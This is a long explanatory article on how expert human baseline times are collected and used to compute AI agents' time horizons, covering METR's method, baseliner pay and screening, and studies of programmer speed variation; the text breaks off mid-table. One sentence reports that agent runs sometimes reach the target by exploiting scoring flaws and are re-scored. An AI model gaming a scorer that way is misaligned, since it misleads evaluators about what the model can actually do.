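# Expert baselines for agentic, software and research engineering tasks

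## What a human baseline measures and how it becomes a time horizon

A human baseline is the recorded time or score of skilled people who attempt the same tasks as an AI agent. An agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, read files and try again after an error. Evaluators collect baselines because a benchmark score is hard to interpret on its own. If an agent completes 40% of a set of programming tasks, that figure depends on both the agent's skill and how hard the benchmark's makers made the tasks, and each generation of models has needed a harder set. Human working time gives these sets a shared unit, because evaluators can time a person on both a three-second question and a project that takes a full working day.

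The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. A time horizon is the task length at which an agent's chance of success, estimated from a fitted curve, equals a stated level, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so errors in the human times cause errors in the time horizon.

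### One task from start to finish

In METR's munge_data task, a person or agent has to write a Python script that converts data in JSON, a common text format for structured records, from one layout to another. The instructions don't state the conversion rules, so the person or agent has to infer them from the example files provided. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the length of this task at 56 minutes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

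To arrive at such figures, METR hires professionals, called baseliners, to attempt tasks, and it times and scores their attempts. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A program scores their work. Most tasks in the suite either have a clear right answer or set a target score, and a baseliner who reaches the target succeeds.

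METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a time. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 45 and 130 minutes (invented figures). The ordinary mean is 68 minutes and the geometric mean is 56, because the one slow attempt raises it less. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, said in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that METR chose the geometric mean because completion times spread out roughly on a logarithmic scale and it did not want a few very slow people to dominate the estimate.

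The agent attempts each task several times because it can pass on one run and fail on the next. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per agent on each task. METR now uses six, each with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent reached the target by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR re-scores those runs. Each task then has a human time and a success rate for the agent. For example, an agent that passes munge_data on three of six runs contributes a data point at 56 minutes of human time and a 50% success rate.

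### Time to succeed, and score in a fixed time

For munge_data, the evaluator fixes the result and measures how long a skilled person needs to reach it. An evaluator can also fix the time and measure what score a skilled person reaches. This suits work with no natural end point, such as making a program faster, where another hour may always bring further gains.

METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering tasks, uses the fixed-time approach, with eight hours per task. In one task, the person or agent has to repair a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs, have been scrambled. A person's score after eight hours can be compared directly with an agent's, but it does not by itself give a task length. Kwa and colleagues therefore assigned eight hours to every RE-Bench task and counted an agent's run as a success if it matched the average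 score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

The 56 minutes for munge_data was measured, while the eight hours for a RE-Bench task is a limit that the designers chose. An ordinary task length is also based only on the times of people who reached the target. When the target is an average score, as in RE-Bench, some of the people whose scores were averaged must have missed it, unless they all scored the same.

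### The three task sets

The 2025 paper combined 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, many in machine learning or cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplied seven. The other 66 were Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a software developer's work that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote the SWAA tasks so that the set would include some that models from before 2023 could do. For example, GPT-2, from 2019, cannot operate a computer, but an evaluator can give it a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the answers.

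Kwa and colleagues give five examples across the range:

| Task | Human time | What the person or agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| find_shell_script | 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| wikipedia_research | 1 minute | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia |
| oxdna_simple | 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| munge_data | 56 minutes | Infer conversion rules from examples and write the script |
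| cuda_backtesting | 8 hours | Write custom graphics-processor code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

According to the paper, the shortest tasks that could be standalone paid projects take about an hour. METR used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and relied on its researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks.

Rein gave AXRP several reasons for focusing on software. The dangers that most concern METR involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and AI developers have put much of their effort into the same fields. A program can also check whether code works far more easily than whether a story is good. He accepted that this focus may make AI systems look more capable than they are in other fields.

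The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a deeper doubt about using length to measure difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, but far fewer people do. If evaluators time only people with the right training, they will record about the same length for both tasks. Rein replied that this was close to the intention. He said older benchmarks already tracked how rare a skill is, and models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but still failed at errands such as booking a flight. Holding expertise fixed might measure something closer to agency, or the number of actions a task requires, though he called this idea speculative.

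METR's own tasks only partly separate expertise from the number of steps. In one hard task, the solver must find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing short fingerprints of data. Rein said this task requires expertise more than a long chain of actions, because the solver has to know which published attack applies and how to adapt it. A task can therefore take humans a long time because it has many steps, or because it has a few steps that require unusual knowledge, which a language model may already have.

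### From task lengths to a horizon

For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the task length and p the predicted probability of success, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit estimates two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same model with logarithms, as a logistic function of β(log h − log t), which shows that equal ratios of time count as equal steps in difficulty. Going from one hour to two raises the difficulty by as much as going from four hours to eight.

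Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other probability q:

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

For q = 0.8 the bracket is one quarter, and the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

An agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on a one-hour task, since t/h is 1/4 and 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8. The same formula gives 67% for a two-hour task and 33% for an eight-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 50% horizon is four hours, where t equals h. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

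This method cannot reliably measure time horizons at much higher success rates. With the same h and β, the formula puts the 99% horizon at about two and a half minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. METR says that measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Two details of the fit matter for later comparisons. HCAST contains families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts twice as much as a single task rather than four times. METR also measures a task's difficulty directly by how long it takes humans. The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that normally infers a question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers. The test-takers here would be the AI agents, but using human time instead lets METR express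 an agent's ability in hours. This works to the extent that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents.

On average, tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI models. Kwa and colleagues found that the mean success rate across models fell steadily as the logarithm of human time increased, which accounted for about 83% of the variation. The fit is uneven in places. For example, success rates jump between the SWAA tasks, which take under a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time.

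Success rates on individual tasks vary widely around the curve. A GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore describes an agent's record over a collection of tasks and is a poor predictor of its chances on any one of them.

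### What a horizon is not

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, though readers often mistake them for how long an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people four hours in well under an hour.

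An evaluator cannot create a long task by bundling short ones together. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do a day of somebody's job, or any fixed share of it. Baseliners start a task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and METR expects that its task lengths overstate the time an established expert would need. Most jobs include work outside software, where horizons can be much longer or shorter. They also involve other people, changing circumstances and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such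 signs of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks that took humans the same amount of time. Performance had improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks, but all of them were scored automatically, so the comparison cannot establish how well agents would do in an ordinary workplace.

### The trend across models

METR measures how fast horizons are growing by plotting many models' horizons against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues did this for 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is about a 3,300-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings, in six years. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80%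 horizons doubled every 204 days. The most recent model, o3, was above the line, which Kwa and colleagues took as a possible sign that growth had sped up since 2024.

The paper places more confidence in the growth rate of time horizons than in any single horizon estimate. Tasks that take humans the same time vary greatly in how hard they are for models. If a suite happens to contain easy ones, every model's horizon rises together and the slope of the trend stays much the same. This holds only for errors that all models share. A flaw in the longest tasks alone would affect only the newest models and would change the slope.

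The main practical limit on measuring time horizons is now the supply of long tasks. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly fails, and few such tasks remain for the best agents. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. By May it warned that the suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

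## Who counts as an expert

METR's figure of 56 minutes for munge_data applies to people like those it timed. Someone who has never programmed would not finish the script, and someone who converts data files every week might need half as long. A task's length is therefore relative to a reference population, the people whose working time serves as the standard. Papers usually call these people "experts", which leaves open their field and level of skill.

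Rein told AXRP that timing random people off the street would not be very useful, because they don't do this work. METR instead looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise who might do the task in their jobs. These people can still differ widely in how long they take. For one of METR's easier tasks, writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data, Rein guessed that an experienced data scientist needs a few minutes and someone more junior needs 15 to 30 minutes.

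### Three reference populations

An evaluator who asks for experts could mean any of three groups. Competent professionals have worked in the field for some years but have not seen the problem in the task before. Specialists have solved problems of exactly that kind. Top engineers at AI laboratories may never have seen the problem either, but they work faster than most professionals on almost any software. Forecasters care especially about the last group, because these engineers do the research that AI might speed up.

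METR's task of attacking a modified version of MD5, the fingerprinting algorithm, shows how far the groups can differ. The hours below are invented:

| Part of the work | Competent security professional | Specialist in attacks on such algorithms | Top AI laboratory engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and understand the right published attack | 5 hours | none | 3 hours |
| Adapt it to the modified version | 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
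| Write and debug the code | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Task length | 10 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |

An agent that solves the task does the same work whichever expert sets the baseline, but it gets credit for a task of ten, four or six hours. The ranking would change with the task. If the task were to speed up language model training, the laboratory engineer would probably be the specialist.

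METR's standard for an expert is a competent professional. Kwa and colleagues define a task's length as the time it takes someone who knows the domain but has no context specific to the task, and they expect people with a few years of professional experience to be able to solve most HCAST tasks. The people METR timed are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times, but they know less about the project than an employee would, which lengthens them.

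Readers can judge such a choice only if the evaluator describes the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people they timed or scored, those people's qualifications and how they recruited them. For experts, it also asks for their exact fields and their education or professional experience, and developers must disclose if all the experts came from a single research group. These questions also fit HCAST well, though the standard was not written for software.

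### How METR found and screened its baseliners

HCAST's human times come from 563 attempts by 140 people, or about four each. METR found these people mainly through its staff's professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The writer Nathan Witkin quotes these details from the HCAST paper in *Against the METR graph*, his critique of the whole method.

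METR also advertised for baseliners on a New Zealand job board. The notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, was open to remote workers anywhere and did not require credentials. METR judged applicants by their work on a paid sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. Such screening removes people who can't do the work, so it should make recorded times shorter than those of a random sample of employed programmers.

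Witkin objects that nobody can generalise from a few people in METR's social circle to all software engineers, let alone to "humans". He is right about humans in general. But his objection is weaker against METR's stated standard, which is skilled professionals, because a screened pool can represent them as long as readers know about the screening.

The small number of successful attempts per task is a more serious problem. The 2025 time-horizon paper used 286 successful HCAST attempts on 97 tasks, which Witkin calculates as about three per task. The average is closer to four without the 21 tasks whose lengths were estimated. With so few attempts, one unusually fast or slow person can change a task's measured length considerably.

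METR says that the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. If experience makes people faster, an hour-long software task contains more work than an hour-long machine learning task, but the two count as equal in the suite.

For the shortest tasks, SWAA, METR used a different reference population and timed its own employees. Its usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which is far too much for a task that takes two seconds, so the employees answered in a web app built for the purpose. The app started timing after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

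### Matching people to tasks

METR tries to give people tasks in their own field, though Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is probably imperfect. The HCAST paper, as quoted by Witkin, says that baseliners sometimes worked on tasks "only loosely aligned" with their expertise and that they had little or no prior experience with the tasks.

METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to set up port forwarding.

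A specialist would save much of the time that other people spend refreshing their memory. Eliminating all of that time would shorten a one-hour task to about 45 minutes. Reading time is harder to save, because a specialist also has to read the instructions. If half of a ten-minute task is reading, someone who does the rest twice as fast still needs seven and a half minutes. Matching people to tasks more closely would therefore tend to shorten long tasks by a larger fraction than short ones.

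Witkin takes these findings as strong evidence that METR's times are too long. The findings show that specialists would be faster, but whether the times are too long depends on whether specialists are the right standard. His separate argument that they are, also drawn from the HCAST paper, is that people at work mostly attempt tasks that they and their employers are confident they can do. An employer with a choice of staff would not pick someone who has to look up port forwarding. However, METR compares its baseliners to new hires and freelancers, who also have to look things up.

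### Pay, supervision and freedom to move on

METR paid HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who completed the task earned half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that baseliners took on it. The fastest person to complete it earned a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. Suppose that three people on $100 an hour all succeed, in two, four and six hours, so that the average is four:

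| Time taken | Hourly pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $200 | $200 | $400 | $800 | $400 |
| 4 hours | $400 | $200 | none | $600 | $150 |
| 6 hours | $600 | $200 | none | $800 | $133 |

Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slowness in anyone who did not expect to win the speed bonus, and that it probably lengthened the recorded times. The slowest person does earn as much as the fastest, but works four hours longer for it. Someone who could spend those hours on another METR task would do better to finish quickly, and only a person with no better use for the time gains by working slowly. Only a few people competed for the speed bonus on each task, so winning it was not so unlikely. The pay formula gave some people a reason to hurry and others a reason to work slowly, but the formula alone is not enough to tell which group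 was larger.

METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio, and its staff reviewed the recordings to prevent cheating, which also made it harder to waste time. According to the job notice, baseliners could take breaks whenever they liked, and METR timed them only while they were working. The recorded times therefore leave out the pauses and interruptions of an ordinary working day and are shorter than the time an employer would see.

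Pay also affects who applies. Kwa and colleagues put the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer at $143.61 an hour. A successful baseliner working at average speed earned $75 an hour on METR's lowest rate and $150 on its highest, so only the top of the scale matched Google's pay. METR wrote in the notice that it might pay more for very skilled people. A stronger pool would have been expensive. METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, according to a reply by one of the time-horizon paper's authors to a critical post, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

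Baseliners could also drop a task. According to Kwa and colleagues, the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move to tasks on which they expected to earn more. People were therefore more likely to finish the tasks that suited them, which partly makes up for the loose matching of people to tasks. It also shortens the recorded times, because METR averages only the successful attempts.

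### Whether people may use AI tools

For HCAST, METR let people search the internet but banned language models. It also told baseliners not to use the coding assistant Copilot, Wolfram Alpha, or online services that require an account. METR discarded attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool. People could connect their usual code editor to METR's server. The HCAST paper reports that in 19 attempts at a qualification task, where people first used this setup, they lost an average of nine minutes to technical problems on a task that took 1.2 hours.

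RE-Bench drew on the same pool of people but allowed AI tools. HCAST's ban on these tools raises time horizons, because its tasks take longer than they would for a professional with an AI assistant. Allowing the tools in RE-Bench lowers horizons. Its tasks always count as eight hours, so the tools can't shorten them but can raise the human scores, which raises the score an agent needs to pass.

How much AI tools help depends on the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (code that trains an existing model further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This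 was a pilot on a single task, so the figure may not carry over to other work. It does show that the condition "AI tools allowed" changes with the model, so a human score recorded with one model's help may be out of date when the next model comes out.

A ban on AI assistants nominally keeps the standard fixed, but it has become harder to apply because many engineers now write code with an assistant every day. An engineer who has done so for two years may be slower without one than a similar engineer was before such tools existed. If so, new baseline times measured under the ban would be longer than the original ones for the same tasks.

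### Faster engineers, and METR's reply

In notes METR published in January 2026, Kwa wrote that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's baseliners. He said that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. He added that METR had to make judgement calls and that "the most important thing was to be consistent". He cares most about how fast horizons grow, and much less about the exact horizon of any one model.

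The reply is sound if laboratory engineers are faster by the same factor on every task, because an error that scales every model's horizon equally doesn't change the growth rate. Suppose one model has a horizon of 15 minutes and another, released 16 months later, has a horizon of four hours. The horizon has doubled four times, or once every four months. If laboratory engineers took half as long on every task, the horizons would be 7.5 minutes and two hours, which is still four doublings.

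Now suppose METR gave the four-hour tasks to people who work twice as fast as those who did the 15-minute tasks. The slower group would have needed eight hours for the long tasks. Measured by that group's speed, the later model's horizon is eight hours, the increase is five doublings, and the doubling time is 3.2 months. METR would have understated the growth despite applying the same written rules throughout.

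METR had reasons to give longer tasks to more skilled people. Rein told AXRP that longer tasks call for more specialised expertise, and that people who have it are harder to find and cost more. METR was also willing to pay extra for skill, so it would have been natural to save the strongest people for tasks that others could not finish. The shortest times come from METR's own staff.

Witkin expects the opposite error. He thinks METR's pool has too few specialists, and that specialists would save the most time on long tasks, since very short tasks leave little time to save. If specialists took half as long on the four-hour tasks and the same time on the 15-minute ones, the increase in the example would be only three doublings, one every 5.3 months. Both errors may be present, because a highly skilled engineer can still be working outside their speciality.

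Kwa and colleagues recalculated their results using only baseliners whose ability they were very confident in, and then using only the fastest or only the slowest time on each task. They describe the results as largely robust. These checks do little to rule out bias from which baseliners attempted which tasks. If the strongest people did the hardest tasks, even the slowest time on a hard task comes from a strong person. Kwa adds in the January notes that the tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so an error that grows with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much. It could matter more for the recent trend, which depends on the longer tasks.

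*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The one bias it could not test was that stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks. Testing this would require a record of who attempted which task. An analyst could then treat the logarithm of each recorded time as the task's difficulty minus the person's speed, and estimate both from people who had attempted some of the same tasks. If the estimated speeds rose with task length, METR's human baseline would reflect faster people on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The estimates would be rough, because each person made only about four attempts and could drop tasks that went badly. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

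## How much skilled programmers differ in speed

METR has only three or four successful attempts on a typical HCAST task, so the accuracy of its estimated length depends on how much skilled people differ in speed. People often claim that the best programmers are ten times as fast as the worst. If two people from METR's pool often differed by that much, the same task could be estimated at one hour or ten. The idea of the "10x programmer" goes back to a 1960s experiment designed to measure something else.

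### The experiment behind the claim

Programmers in the 1960s often handed in their code and waited hours for the output. Time-sharing systems, then new, let them test a program from a terminal. In 1968 Sackman, Erikson and Grant compared the two ways of working in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*.

Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs. One program, Algebra, had to evaluate equations that a user typed in. The other, Maze, had to find the only path through a 20-by-20-cell maze. Six programmers debugged Algebra at a terminal and Maze offline, where they waited two hours for every run, and the other six did the reverse. Debugging time ran from when a program compiled without serious errors to when it passed a standard set of tests.

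People debugged faster at the terminal, but the researchers thought the differences between individuals might matter more in practice. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28:1. For the Maze program, the ratio was 26:1.

Dickey's *Programmer Variability* (1981) re-examined the individual results and found that these two people had worked under very different conditions. The person who took 170 hours wrote the program in machine language, the processor's own instructions, and debugged it offline. The person who took six hours worked at a terminal and used a high-level language, which is much easier to read and correct. After allowing for these differences and for people's knowledge of the time-sharing system, Dickey attributed a range of only 5:1 to the programmers themselves.

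Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made fewer corrections and arrived at a higher ratio. Comparing only people who had debugged the same program in the same way lowered the ratio to 14:1, and excluding the three who had not used the high-level language lowered it to 9.5:1. That still leaves a roughly tenfold gap between slowest and fastest, but each group started with only six people, and the high ratios usually came from one very slow person.

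### Later studies

Prechelt also collected working times from other experiments, covering 614 people and 61 tasks. For each group, he divided the median time of the slower half by the median time of the faster half (equivalently, the 75th percentile by the 25th). The ratio was typically about 2:1. Times varied more for writing programs and less for reviewing code. Most of the participants were computer science students. In most of the experiments, some people saved time by handing in worse work, so the times don't fully measure how well they did.

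In *Substantiating programmer variability* (1981), Curtis accepted Dickey's criticism but offered other data in which programmers still varied enormously. McConnell, who defends the tenfold claim in *Origins of 10X*, reports that Curtis had 60 programmers debug code and judged that talk of order-of-magnitude differences seemed justified.

Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister ran programming contests in which professionals did the same task at their own workplaces. Their 1985 paper covered 166 people from 35 organisations. McConnell gives a ratio of 5.6:1 between the slowest and fastest people who finished, and Prechelt gives 1.9:1 between the slower and faster halves. About 10% did not finish. McConnell counts them as support for the claim of tenfold differences, because the gap between finishing and never finishing is "essentially infinite". Farnam Street's *increasing the productivity of computer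 programmers and engineers* (2012) reports a 10:1 gap in the larger series of contests, which included more than 600 developers from 92 companies.

In 2019, Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published the largest study of people doing identical exercises, which he summarised in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nexus Decode, 2020). Programmers on a training course recorded how long they took on ten exercises that each needed two hours or more. Nichols analysed the 494 who used C and completed all ten. On single exercises, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, but the middle half of the group took between about 0.6 and 1.25 times the average.

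| Source of the data | People compared | Slowest to fastest | 75th to 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sackman and colleagues, debugging Algebra | 12, mixed conditions | 28:1 | not given |
| The same task, as corrected by Prechelt | 6, same condition | 14:1 | 3.3:1 |
| DeMarco and Lister | 166, including those who did not finish | 5.6:1 among finishers | 1.9:1 |
| Nichols, single exercises | 494 | up to 55:1 | about 2:1 |

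McConnell compares the best programmer with the worst and concludes from these and other studies, with ratios from about 5:1 to 25:1, that research strongly supports the tenfold claim. Prechelt compares a typical fast programmer with a typical slow one and concludes that typical differences are closer to 2:1. Because they compare different groups, they disagree less than it seems. An evaluator who times a few people will mostly get people from the middle of the range, so Prechelt's comparison is more useful for human baselines.

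In newer data from working professionals, the differences fall between these two figures. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* combined Nichols's data with three sets from hired developers, for 21 tasks in all. The developers' solutions had to be of acceptable quality, which removes much of the problem with Prechelt's data. On average, the programmer at the 90th percentile for speed was four times as fast as the one at the 10th. In the set with the longest task, a web project that took an average of 41 hours, the ratio was 3.8:1.

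### Four sources of a ratio

The ratio of two people's times can reflect lasting differences between them, variation in each person's speed from task to task, differences in tools, and luck, so it may not measure skill alone.

Tools can account for a large part of the difference in speed. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) discusses an experiment in which people solved one problem in seven programming languages. The slowest took 105 times as long as the fastest. Among those who used Java, the times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17:1. The workplace may matter too. Nichols reports that DeMarco and Lister claimed organisations differed almost as much as individuals.

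To separate lasting differences between programmers from other variation, researchers need the same people to do several tasks. In Nichols's study of 494 programmers, 482 were faster than average on at least one of the ten exercises, and 415 were slower than average on at least one. A programmer's rank typically varied by about 249 places across the exercises. Nichols attributed about half of the variation to lasting differences between people. Jørgensen analysed the logarithms of the same times and put the share at 63%. He found a share of 64% among 20 experienced Norwegian professionals who each did five tasks.

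The remaining third or more comes from both luck and how well the task suits the person. One programmer may know a method that suits the exercise, while another of equal skill happens to look for the bug in the right file first. An experimenter could separate the two only by giving someone the same task twice. Sackman and colleagues had already dismissed this as meaningless because the second attempt is no longer the same problem for that person. Evaluators who time people to set baselines for AI face the same limit.

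Luck also affects comparisons between small groups. Lampson argued in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* that even a 60% difference in coding time between the two groups of six could have arisen by chance. An evaluator who gives two small groups different tasks can easily mistake a chance difference between the groups for a difference between the tasks.

Years of experience are a poor predictor of programming speed. Jørgensen found that more experienced programmers were slightly slower both in Nichols's data and among the 20 Norwegian professionals, although the difference among the Norwegians could easily have been chance. METR's software baseliners had more experience than its machine learning baseliners, but that alone is weak evidence that they worked faster.

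### Why the slowest-to-fastest ratio misleads

The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest tends to grow with the number of people measured, even when nothing else changes, because each additional person can widen the range but can't narrow it.

A simple model shows how large this effect is. Suppose that the logarithms of people's times on a task follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. This is a reasonable approximation: Jørgensen found that it gave the best fit for ten of his 21 tasks, and most of the others fitted a similarly skewed curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. The 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and the 10th lies the same distance below, so their ratio is

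e^(2 × 1.28 × σ)

With σ = 0.78, a value explained under estimated durations, this ratio is about 7. It stays at 7 however many people an evaluator times. For the slowest and fastest of n people, the typical ratio is

e^(d × σ)

where d is the average gap between the highest and lowest of n draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For four people d is 2.06 and the ratio is about 5. For twelve people d is 3.26 and the ratio is about 13. Both groups come from the same population, but a reader who saw only the extremes would conclude that programmers in the second group differed far more in skill.

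The model also explains most of Nichols's extreme results. Jørgensen's analysis of those data implies a σ of about 0.59, smaller than the 0.78 used here. Among 494 people, a σ of 0.59 typically produces a slowest-to-fastest ratio of about 36:1. A ratio of 55:1 on one exercise is therefore unsurprising, and we don't need a special class of exceptional programmers to explain it. For the same reason, the fastest time among many teams in a competition is a poor guide to how long a typical team would take.

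### A task timed on one to four people

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the right average for this model. If each person works independently, the standard error of that mean on the logarithmic scale is σ divided by the square root of the number of people. The table below assumes that σ is 0.78 and that the task's true length is 60 minutes, where true length means the geometric mean for everyone in the reference population.

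| People timed | Typical slowest-to-fastest ratio | Range that holds 95% of measured lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 13 minutes to 4.6 hours |
| 2 | 2.4:1 | 20 minutes to 2.9 hours |
| 3 | 3.7:1 | 25 minutes to 2.4 hours |
| 4 | 5:1 | 28 minutes to 2.1 hours |
| 12 | 13:1 | 39 minutes to 1.6 hours |

Timing more people on a task makes its measured length more accurate and also widens the gap between the slowest and fastest person. So a wide gap is no reason to trust a task's length less than that of a task with only one recorded time.

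Screening baseliners should help. Jørgensen's Norwegian professionals had a σ of about 0.45, which would narrow the range for three people to between 36 minutes and 1.7 hours. But screening can only reduce lasting differences between people. Even if all baseliners were equally skilled, the variation Jørgensen found within individuals would leave a single recorded time uncertain by a factor of 1.7 to 2 in either direction.

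Similar completion times among successful baseliners can also be misleading when many others failed. On the hardest task in one of Jørgensen's data sets, only 15 of 100 developers produced an acceptable solution. Among those 15, the 90th percentile for speed was 1.26 times the 10th, the smallest spread of all 21 tasks. Their times are little guide to how long the other 85 would have needed.

Errors from chance partly cancel when METR fits a curve to many tasks, provided that different people attempted them. If one unusually fast person did several of the long tasks, the estimated lengths of those tasks would all be too short. Chance matters most when someone cites a single task as evidence of what an agent can do. If one baseliner took four hours, the model's 95% range for the task's true length is about 50 minutes to 18 hours.

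## Familiarity with the codebase

A software maintainer can sometimes fix in five minutes a fault that takes a skilled outsider more than an hour, because the outsider first has to learn things the maintainer already knows. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge "context" and define it as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A person has high context if they already know the project well and low context if they are new to it.

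### What context saves

Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer fixing a bug. The maintainer remembers earlier bugs in the same package and can guess the cause, knows the codebase well enough to open the right file at once, and knows whether their organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. They normally have the software already running on their machine, while a newcomer has to install it and work out how to build and test it. A newcomer whose fix works may still have to redo it because it breaks the project's conventions or leaves out something reviewers expect.

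Some of the extra time a newcomer needs is fixed, such as the time to install the software, which takes as long for a one-line fix as for a week's work. Other parts probably grow with the task, because a larger change touches more of the program. If most of the extra time is fixed, a lack of context lengthens short tasks by a much larger factor than long ones, which would affect the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level.

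METR designed its HCAST tasks to need little context, so familiarity should matter less there than in ordinary work.

### METR's pull-request experiment

To see how much context matters in ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from one of METR's code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated tasks, so they split it, which made six in total. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt the same work. They also tested the AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the six tasks.

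Maintainers scored each solution as they would a pull request (a proposed change reviewed before it enters the shared code). A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio of times | o1's average score |
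|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 0.875 |
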